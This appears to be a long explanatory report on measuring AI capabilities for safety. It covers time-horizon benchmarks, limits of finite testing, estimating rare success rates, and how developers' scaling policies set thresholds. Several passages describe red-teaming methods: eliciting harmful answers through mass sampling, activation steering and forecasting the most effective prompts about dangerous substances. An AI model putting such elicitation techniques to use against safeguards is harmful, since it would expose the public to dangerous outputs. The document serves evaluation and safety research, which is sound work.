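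Saturation is a particular problem for safety because evaluators can no longer put an upper bound on a model's ability. They can argue that a model that fails the hardest tasks is less capable than those tasks require, but once a model passes them, they learn only that its ability is above that level. Loss is appealing as a measure partly because it has no such ceiling until a model's predictions are close to the best possible.

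METR's time horizon shows how this happens. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable systems, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports. To calculate the horizon, METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and fits a curve to the model's results. With t for the person's time, H for the horizon and β for the steepness of the curve, the curve is

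chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

so that a task of length H has a 50 percent chance. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours, there are ten of them, and β is 0.6. A model with a horizon of 20 hours should solve about five of the ten, and a model with a horizon of 60 hours about seven. Luck alone often produces a difference of two tasks, so the test can hardly distinguish the two models, although one has three times the horizon of the other.

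Real estimates had become this uncertain by early 2026. In January, METR (2026) said that its updated task set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings. METR's trend at the time was one doubling about every four months, so the interval covered more than a year of progress. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

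As task tests become less informative, an outside evaluator depends more on the company it is evaluating. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not set a bound. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread detailed instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. That conclusion also relied on past trends and on information from Anthropic. By November, METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and what Anthropic had told METR.

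The human task times that the curve is based on are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR suspects that its horizons are instead too long, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does such work every day, so they take longer.

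Equal proportional increases in a time horizon may not be equally difficult to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A horizon can grow quickly in one range and slowly in the next even if models improve at a steady rate.

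On 20 November 2026, METR published new results with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also says in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The trend continued on tasks that a program can check. Faisal reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

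The longer tasks brought new problems. Most of their human completion times are estimates, according to Faisal, which is understandable when a single attempt would take an expert a whole week. The update also included a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers did not consider any of them useful, though they rated the best recent model, Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

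These results show a weakness that evaluators could not detect with the older tasks, but there are too few results to show how quickly it is disappearing. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that judgement tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". This matters for safety because automating AI research would require choosing good directions as well as writing working code. Evaluators who rely on the checkable tasks could announce too early that a model can automate AI research, but the judgement tasks provide little data for predicting when one will.

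### What a finite test can certify

Better tasks and more attempts would reduce many of these errors. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask which claims about a model a finite number of tests could ever support. They assume that the evaluator can send inputs to the model and score the outputs but can't look inside it. They also assume that the evaluator knows exactly which tasks the claim covers, which most safety evaluators don't know.

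Claims about averages are easy to test. If testers draw enough tasks at random from a known distribution, the average result will be close to the model's true average on that distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 tasks are enough to estimate a success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, regardless of the model's size or design.

Evaluators usually want averages for several situations at once, such as different languages or groups of users. If the situations have nothing in common, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to the number of situations, because results from one provide no information about the others. When they overlap, the testers can draw tasks from a shared pool and give each result more or less weight depending on how common that task is in each situation. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of tests then grows at most in proportion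 to

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where m is the number of situations, ε is the permitted error, δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it, and V measures how badly the best shared pool matches the situation it fits worst. With good overlap, V stays small, and adding situations costs little.

It is much harder to verify a claim that allows no exceptions, such as that a model always adds correctly or that no prompt can get a certain kind of answer from it. Wu and colleagues study programs that take a string of n bits and output 1 if the model fails on that input and 0 otherwise. The evaluator has to estimate the number of failures to within a margin M.

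The proof compares two programs. One never fails. The other fails only on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. If the evaluator makes T tests, the chance that any of them lands in the block is at most

T × (2M + 1) / 2^n

When this value is at most a quarter, the evaluator has at least a three-in-four chance of seeing no failures, whichever of the two programs it is testing. Any estimate it gives after seeing no failures must be wrong by more than M for one of them. Choosing the tests at random or adapting them to earlier results doesn't help.

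There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs. If a program fails on a block of 1,001 consecutive inputs, 274 million tests could miss the whole block at least three-quarters of the time. Such a program can be very simple, since it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. The evaluator therefore can't rule it out by assuming that real systems are too simple to hide such failures.

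The same evaluator would get the average almost exactly right, because 1,001 failures in 1.1 trillion inputs is a rate of about one in a billion. That would be excellent for an ordinary product. But the average would be the wrong measure if the block contained the prompts that bring out a dangerous ability and an attacker could find one.

Wu and colleagues proved the theorem for Boolean circuits, a simple type of program. They expect something similar to hold for neural networks but have not proved it, so the theorem does not show that language models behave this way. It also covers the worst case over all small circuits, and for some restricted types of program a few random tests are enough. For example, two different parity functions, which check whether certain bits contain an odd number of ones, disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so random testing soon exposes a wrong one. To certify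 that a model lacks an ability, an evaluator therefore needs a reason to think its behaviour on the tested inputs is connected to its behaviour on the rest. Showing that a model has an ability requires no such assumption, since reliable success on the task under one setup is enough.

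## How can a success rate be estimated when every attempt fails?

A model that fails a dangerous task a hundred times in a row may have a success rate of 1 percent, one in ten billion, or zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that too small a sample almost always shows no successes, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10^(−10) from one of 10^(−20). The difference matters when attackers or millions of users make far more attempts than the evaluators did. Researchers have several ways to estimate rates too low for ordinary tests, and some use the model's loss, which directly connects the two definitions of capability.

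### What loss on a known solution guarantees

Suppose evaluators have a reference solution, which is a known correct answer to the task. Because token probabilities multiply, the model's loss on the solution determines its chance of writing exactly that text. For N tokens with a loss of L nats per token,

P(reference solution) = e^(−NL)

The model succeeds if it writes any correct solution, and the reference is only one of them. Therefore

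success rate ≥ e^(−NL)

A loss of 0.1 nats per token is low, but over 200 tokens it adds up to 20 nats. The guaranteed success rate is then e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion. Guaranteeing even a 1 percent success rate would require a loss of at most 0.023 nats per token.

The true rate may be far higher. For example, the solution might be a program with 20 variables, where the model is equally likely to give each variable either of two names. About a million versions of the program would then work equally well, and the success rate would be at least 0.2 percent. The choice of names, which doesn't affect whether the program works, accounts for 13.9 of the 20 nats.

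A low total loss on a correct solution therefore shows that a model can do a task, but the model may still be able to do it if the loss is high. The guarantee holds only for the model and prompt on which evaluators measured the loss, and only if the software samples tokens from the model's own probabilities.

The estimate needs an extra step for models that reason before answering, because the reasoning changes the probability of the solution. Evaluators could let the model reason ten times, compute e^(−NL) for the reference solution after each attempt, and average the ten probabilities. Suppose the total loss is 20 nats after nine of the attempts and 2 nats after the tenth. The average probability is 1.4 percent. Averaging the losses first would give about 1 in 80 million, a large underestimate, because it gives too little weight to the one line of reasoning that works.

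### Counting very rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, estimated success rates by sampling on a very large scale, because a task can have many solutions. Their method, PassUntil, checks each answer as the model produces it and stops after r successes. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and made at most about 100,000 attempts. A model that needs 40,000 attempts to get one right answer scores 0.0025 percent, whereas an ordinary test would almost certainly record zero.

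Estimates from a single success are too high on average. At a true rate of 1 percent, the average value of 1/K, where K is the number of attempts made, is 4.7 percent, because early successes produce very large estimates. Waiting for two successes and computing 1/(K − 1) would remove this bias.

The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the largest one's success rate. They assumed that the loss on each token of a correct answer falls towards zero as a power of the number of parameters P. The success rate then follows

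success rate = e^(−cP^(−α))

where c and α are constants. They fitted a separate curve to each question. For questions too hard for the small models, they measured the loss on the correct answer and converted it to a success rate, using the relationship they had seen on easier questions.

| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.990% | 5.987% |
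| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films from emojis) | 0.261% | 0.311% |

The first forecast was off by 0.05 percent of the true value, but the last was 19 percent too high. All four were short extrapolations, since the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest.

Hu and colleagues also used eight tasks to test whether models could pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rates rose faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

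Massive sampling suits short programs, which a computer can check in seconds. If an agent needs an hour for each attempt, 100,000 attempts take more than eleven years of running time.

### Milestones and expert help

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in their 2024 evaluations of dangerous capabilities, used two methods that estimate a low success rate with fewer attempts than direct sampling needs. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains both methods and tests them against known success rates.

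The first method divides a task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. Testers start the agent at each milestone with the earlier work already done and measure how often it reaches the next one. With M_i for passing milestone i,

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(M_n | M_(n−1))

If an agent passes each of four milestones 10 percent of the time, its estimated success rate is 1 in 10,000. Testers would need about 10,000 complete runs to expect one success, but a hundred runs at each milestone would give a fair estimate of all four rates.

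The second method is for tasks on which the agent gets stuck. At each step, the agent generates several possible actions, and software ranks them by the probability the model gave them. An expert then picks the first one that would make progress. Picking the action ranked i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, so the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone is the product of

1 / (i(i + 1))

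over all the steps. If the expert picks the first, first and third options, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or 1 in 48.

Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten tasks that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o sometimes solved. They compared each estimate with the share of 100 ordinary runs that ended in the right answer.

| Task | Measured success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert-help estimate |
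|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a program | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 58% | 44% | 3% |

The milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks. On seven, the measured rate was above the estimate's 97.5 percent confidence interval. When the researchers counted a run as successful only if it had passed every milestone in order, the measured rate fell outside the interval on just one task. So most of the error came from agents that reached the right answer without passing every milestone in order. The researchers had picked tasks in which each step depends on the one before, so the bias is probably worse on more open-ended work.

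The milestone method is meant for rare successes, but only one of the ten tasks had a success rate below 25 percent. On that task the estimate was 30 times too low, although the measured rate is based on only three successes. Multiplying every estimate by the same factor wouldn't fix the method, because the ratio of the measured rate to the estimate ranged from 1.01 to 30.

The expert-help estimates were much worse and had little relation to the measured rates. Even the first option counts as one bit of help, so every step, however easy, at least halves the estimate. The doubling task has eight trivial steps, and eight halvings gave an estimate of 0.4 percent for an agent that succeeded 96 percent of the time. The researchers also left out runs that failed despite the expert's help, which should have biased the estimates upward.

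*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) recommends using milestones to capture gradual improvement. Milestones can do this even if multiplying their success rates gives the wrong success rate for the whole task.

### When the stages don't multiply

Starting a new run at each milestone can bias the estimate even if there is only one route. Suppose an agent chooses a good plan in 10 percent of its runs and passes both milestones in those runs, but fails both in the rest. Its true success rate is 10 percent. Testers who start new runs at each milestone would measure a 10 percent pass rate at both, multiply the two rates, and estimate 1 percent.

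The estimate can also be too high. An agent may find it easier to continue from a human's tidy work than from its own, or it may be able to solve each part of a problem separately but not combine them. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) describes such a "composition gap" in mathematical reasoning. When models worked unaided, their attempts contained the answer to a given milestone in only 14 to 17 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 5 percent for answers from unrelated problems.

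Multiplying per-step success rates works much better when every step has one known right answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and gives the model a fixed strategy. The researchers could estimate the per-step success rate from a random sample of steps, and the error rate hardly changed as they added disks. Few dangerous tasks have a known strategy that fixes every move.

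*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what can be concluded when an agent also fails at every milestone. If an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four equally hard milestones, then at 97.5 percent confidence its success rate on each is at most 8.8 percent, and its chance of passing all four in a row is at most about 1 in 16,600. Forty failures on the whole task would only have shown that its success rate was below 8.8 percent.

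An attacker won't stop after one run, so the risk also depends on whether a failure erases earlier progress. Suppose a task has four milestones, the agent has a 1 percent chance of passing a milestone on each attempt, and the attacker can make 100 attempts in total. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the chance of completing the task is about 1 in a million. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the chance is 1.8 percent.

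Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the record of ten failures at each milestone to calculate how many attempts an attacker could make before testers can no longer guarantee a risk below 1 percent. The limit is at least 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but only 10 if they erase none. Someone trying to break into a network can often keep the access already gained, so 10 may be the more realistic limit. Even that limit assumes that no other route exists and that the agent does no better in real use than from the prepared starting points, and the failures provide no evidence for either assumption.

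### Sampling from an altered model

The guarantee from loss counts only one correct solution, but importance sampling extends the calculation to many. Evaluators alter the model so that it produces the target output more often, take k samples from the altered version, and judge each one. Their estimate for the original model is

(1/k) Σ h(y) × p(y) / q(y)

where h(y) is 1 if output y meets the target and 0 otherwise, p(y) is its probability under the original model, and q(y) is its probability under the altered one. Evaluators can compute both probabilities from the two models' total losses on y. If an output has a probability of 1 in a million under the original model and 1 in a thousand under the altered one, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a success.

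Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, shifted the internal activations of open models towards harmful answers. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. Many prompts occasionally produce harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it always produced the most likely token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them when 10,000 answers were sampled for each request.

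Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, changed the model's weights instead and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They tested simple events defined by whether certain tokens appeared. For those rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples from GPT-2, 95 percent of the estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The largest model they tested had only 2.6 billion parameters.

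Another approach, weighted ensemble sampling, leaves the model unchanged. Højmark and colleagues had suggested this method, which comes from physics, and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to text. The software generates many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to reach the target. It then copies promising answers and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights of those that remain so that each group's total weight stays the same. For example, it might replace one promising answer with a weight of 1 percent by ten copies with a weight of 0.1 percent each. If two of the copies reach the target and no other answer does, the estimated success rate is 0.2 percent. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the software groups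 the answers, although poor grouping makes it noisier.

These methods have mostly estimated how often models produce harmful text that they can already write. The results therefore describe the models' tendency to produce such text more than their ability to do so.

### From hundreds of prompts to a deployment

Users send many different prompts, and the most effective one may work far better than any the testers tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how effective the best prompt will be in a much larger set. They first measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a specified behaviour. With p(n) for the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

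−ln p(n) = A × n^(−b)

and fit A and b to the ten most effective prompts in the test. When the behaviour is one exact output, −ln p is the model's total loss on that output, so the formula is a scaling law for loss in which the number of prompts takes the place of compute.

Suppose the best prompt in 100 succeeds once in a million tries and the best in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The total loss on the output has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2 nats. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the best prompt in 10,000 will succeed 0.2 percent of the time, the best in 100,000 1.7 percent, and the best in a million 6.5 percent.

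Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, generated prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the most effective prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to succeed. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, but some were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

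Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, so they didn't count answers that gave the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would produce the keyword more than half the time. But a keyword doesn't show that the instructions in an answer would work. The forecasts also depend on future prompts resembling the test prompts, and a determined attacker will adapt.

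*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates to more attempts at the same tasks instead of more prompts. It fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to the success rates across a set of tasks and uses it to calculate pass@k. This was more accurate than extending a power law fitted to the first few attempts. But if the model fails every attempt at every task, the best-fitting success rate is zero, so the method needs successes on some easier tasks.

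### Forecasts that a developer can check

Among developers, OpenAI seems to come closest to reporting such estimates routinely. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI's researchers take real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next response, and count how often it misbehaves. They can compare the result with real use after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at any data on real use.

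AlgeriaTech reports that OpenAI's forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.5, and sometimes by about a factor of ten. It also says the method can't reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages would occur about 12,500 times a day. The forecasts measure what a model tends to do in ordinary conversations, so they provide little evidence of whether it could complete a dangerous task that few users request.

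### Long tasks with many routes

All the methods for estimating ability become less reliable as tasks get longer. If an agent wrote 20,000 tokens in a successful run, with a loss of 0.1 nats per token, the total loss is 2,000 nats and the guaranteed success rate is about 10^(−869). The agent might still succeed half the time, because it could complete the task in an enormous number of slightly different ways. Adding more reference solutions would barely raise the guaranteed rate.

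Importance sampling doesn't require a list of solutions, but small differences between the two models multiply over a long run. If their probabilities differ by about 5 percent at each token, at random in either direction, the weights p/q typically vary by a factor of about 1,200 after 20,000 tokens. A few samples then dominate the estimate. If the altered model rarely takes one of the successful routes, most estimates will be too low and an occasional one will be far too high. Weighted ensemble sampling depends on early signs of success, which an agent's unfinished work may not show.

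Testers can define separate milestones for each route they know of, but not for routes nobody has thought of. Since most of these errors make the estimate too low, an alarming estimate for a long task deserves more trust than a reassuring one.

The success rate is also harder to estimate for agents that learn from their mistakes, because it changes from one attempt to the next. An agent with a constant success rate of 1 percent has an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. If an agent's rate starts at 1 percent and rises by one percentage point after each failure, the chance is about 90 percent.

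## Which definition do safety rules use?

A thorough test for a dangerous ability can take weeks of experts' time, so a developer can't run one on every new version of a model. The leading companies' first safety policies dealt with this by using a quantity tied to training to determine when a company had to test. Whether a model counted as dangerous depended on the tasks it could do, or help people do.

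### Effective compute

The training quantity was usually effective compute. A developer with better algorithms or data gets a stronger model from the same number of operations, so effective compute is the number of operations an older method would have needed to match the new model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it as training compute multiplied by the "compute multipliers" that researchers discover. If a company doubles its training compute and makes training three times as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold.

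To estimate effective compute from loss, a developer fits a scaling law to models trained with the old method and finds the point on the curve where the loss equals the new model's. Suppose the old method reaches a loss of 1.00 with 10^24 operations, the lowest possible loss is 0.60, and the avoidable part falls in proportion to C^(−0.15). A new model uses 2 × 10^24 operations and has a loss of 0.92, so the avoidable loss has fallen from 0.40 to 0.32. To match it, the old method would need

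(0.40 / 0.32)^(1/0.15) ≈ 4.4

times as many operations as before. Extra compute accounts for a factor of 2 and better methods for a factor of 2.2. The answer depends heavily on the lowest possible loss, which nobody can measure directly. If it is 0.50 and the exponent stays the same, effective compute has risen only 3.2-fold.

Developers can do the same with benchmark scores. If each tenfold increase in compute added 10 points to a capability index under the old method, a model that scores 6 points higher has about four times the effective compute. The two estimates differ when post-training improves a model without changing its loss. The base models of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, so by that measure effective compute hardly rose. But the finished o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, which would be a 35-fold rise at the example rate above. A testing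 rule based on loss would have required no new tests for o1, while one based on the index would have required a full round.

Estimates of how fast training methods improve vary for similar reasons. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a rate of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025 when post-training is included, compared with an earlier estimate of about threefold for pretraining alone. If training compute stayed constant, effective compute would rise fourfold in 15 months at the lowest of these rates and in four months at the highest. The higher rates describe how quickly efficient models catch up with abilities that other models already have, so progress at the frontier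 may be slower.

### The first triggers for testing

Each company chose a different multiple.

| Policy | Increase in effective compute that triggers tests | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | every three months of fine-tuning progress |

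If effective compute increased a hundredfold, these rules would trigger six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's first policy gave loss on a test set as an example of how to track the increase. The three-month rules covered improvements from post-training and better tools, which loss would not measure.

Anthropic also wanted a safety margin. Its evaluators were supposed to design tests that would flag a model at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If a model only just passed, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be at two-thirds of the dangerous level.

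To design such a test, evaluators have to predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do. Anthropic (2026) found after its policy's first year that the available techniques couldn't support confident predictions of this kind, and that the tests in one field had not been designed around the sixfold margin. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason before answering or picking the best of several answers, and one round of testing finished three days late.

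In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but dropped the sixfold margin and extended the three-month interval to six months, because frequent deadlines had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

### What replaced the multiples

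Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold trigger too. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it concludes that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

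An improvement from any source can trigger this rule, including reinforcement learning that leaves loss unchanged. But the rule depends on Anthropic's judgement of what counts as significant, whereas an auditor with access to the data could check whether effective compute had risen fourfold.

Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It had already run into this problem with AI research. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The rewrite later that month also turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest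 protections would set the pace.

The other two companies had dropped their multiples earlier. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision replaced them with regular testing and alert thresholds. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has covered any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address.

### How the thresholds are worded

The capability thresholds are task-based. For biology, Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher threshold covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new weapons of this kind. The policy's example of a potential user is a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates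 from leading programmes.

Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but OpenAI's April 2025 framework does. A model reaches the framework's High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

Models can cross Anthropic's threshold for AI research in two ways. They cross it if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it through "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the previous rate of progress in overall capabilities. It must also be plausible that much of this increase comes from automating research, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

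Effective compute is still used here to explain what "twice the rate" means. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one, or 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three times its normal rate on a logarithmic scale.

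The speed-up for individual researchers would have to be even larger, because developing new ideas takes computing power for experiments as well as people's time. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter about equally, labour would have to speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed by late 2026 is perhaps tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

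### From a biology test to a decision

A threshold about helping people with basic technical backgrounds doesn't specify a test score, so developers have to argue whether a given score meets the threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes three methods.

The check that takes the least effort is to compare the new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already judged safe, the developer may conclude that it is safe too. Perplexity on scientific text can help with this comparison during training, before the model is ready for ordinary benchmarks. Loss therefore helps developers decide which models to examine more closely, even though the threshold isn't defined in terms of loss.

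In the second method, evaluators look for bottlenecks. If experts think that a lack of laboratory skill stops most novices, evaluators test whether the model enables novices to carry out laboratory procedures. When no clear bottleneck is left, they can simulate a large part of the threat, giving some novices the model and others only ordinary resources, and compare how many in each group complete the steps.

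Anthropic had to make such a decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed it to release a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the threshold, or if stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, were in place. In one trial, people who drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic didn't conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards. These included classifiers that block dangerous requests and better protection of the model's weights.

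In that case, uncertainty was a reason for caution. The same principle is harder to follow for the AI research threshold, because the extra safeguards would slow down the company's own research.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

Anthropic first tried to show that its models were below the research threshold partly by surveying its staff on how much the models helped them. METR (2026) reviewed the case for Opus 4.6 and found it inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

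By August, the company was more precise, acknowledging in its public risk report a considerable speed-up from AI but putting it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a caveat that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

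METR published a broader assessment on the same day, 5 November, using Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

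METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but other factors unrelated to AI had probably contributed to the gains in late 2025. METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, some employees put the figure as high as twelvefold, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long.

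The estimate depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that an earlier Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at about 1.7 and that including newer internal models raised it to 1.9. The internal models are also evidence against the idea that progress made a single jump with the first Mythos model. EconoTimes reports two of METR's other caveats, that Anthropic may have tuned its models too closely to the benchmarks and that its index had previously grown comparatively slowly.

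Outsiders can't answer these questions from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

Measuring progress by loss instead would not settle the matter. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Kaplan's article, lists the values on Anthropic's loss curve:

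| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.2 | late 2026 | 0.237 |
| Strongest internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Loss fell by about 0.020 a year between the first two models. From April to November 2026, it fell by 0.025 if the internal model counts, which is a yearly rate of 0.043, about 2.1 times as fast. If only released models count, it fell by 0.013 over those months, about half as much. Calculations from so few points are rough, and these favour the internal model because Anthropic had not yet spent time preparing it for release. But they show that a rule requiring "double the rate of progress" needs to specify which models count as well as how to measure them.

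### Meeting a threshold in advance

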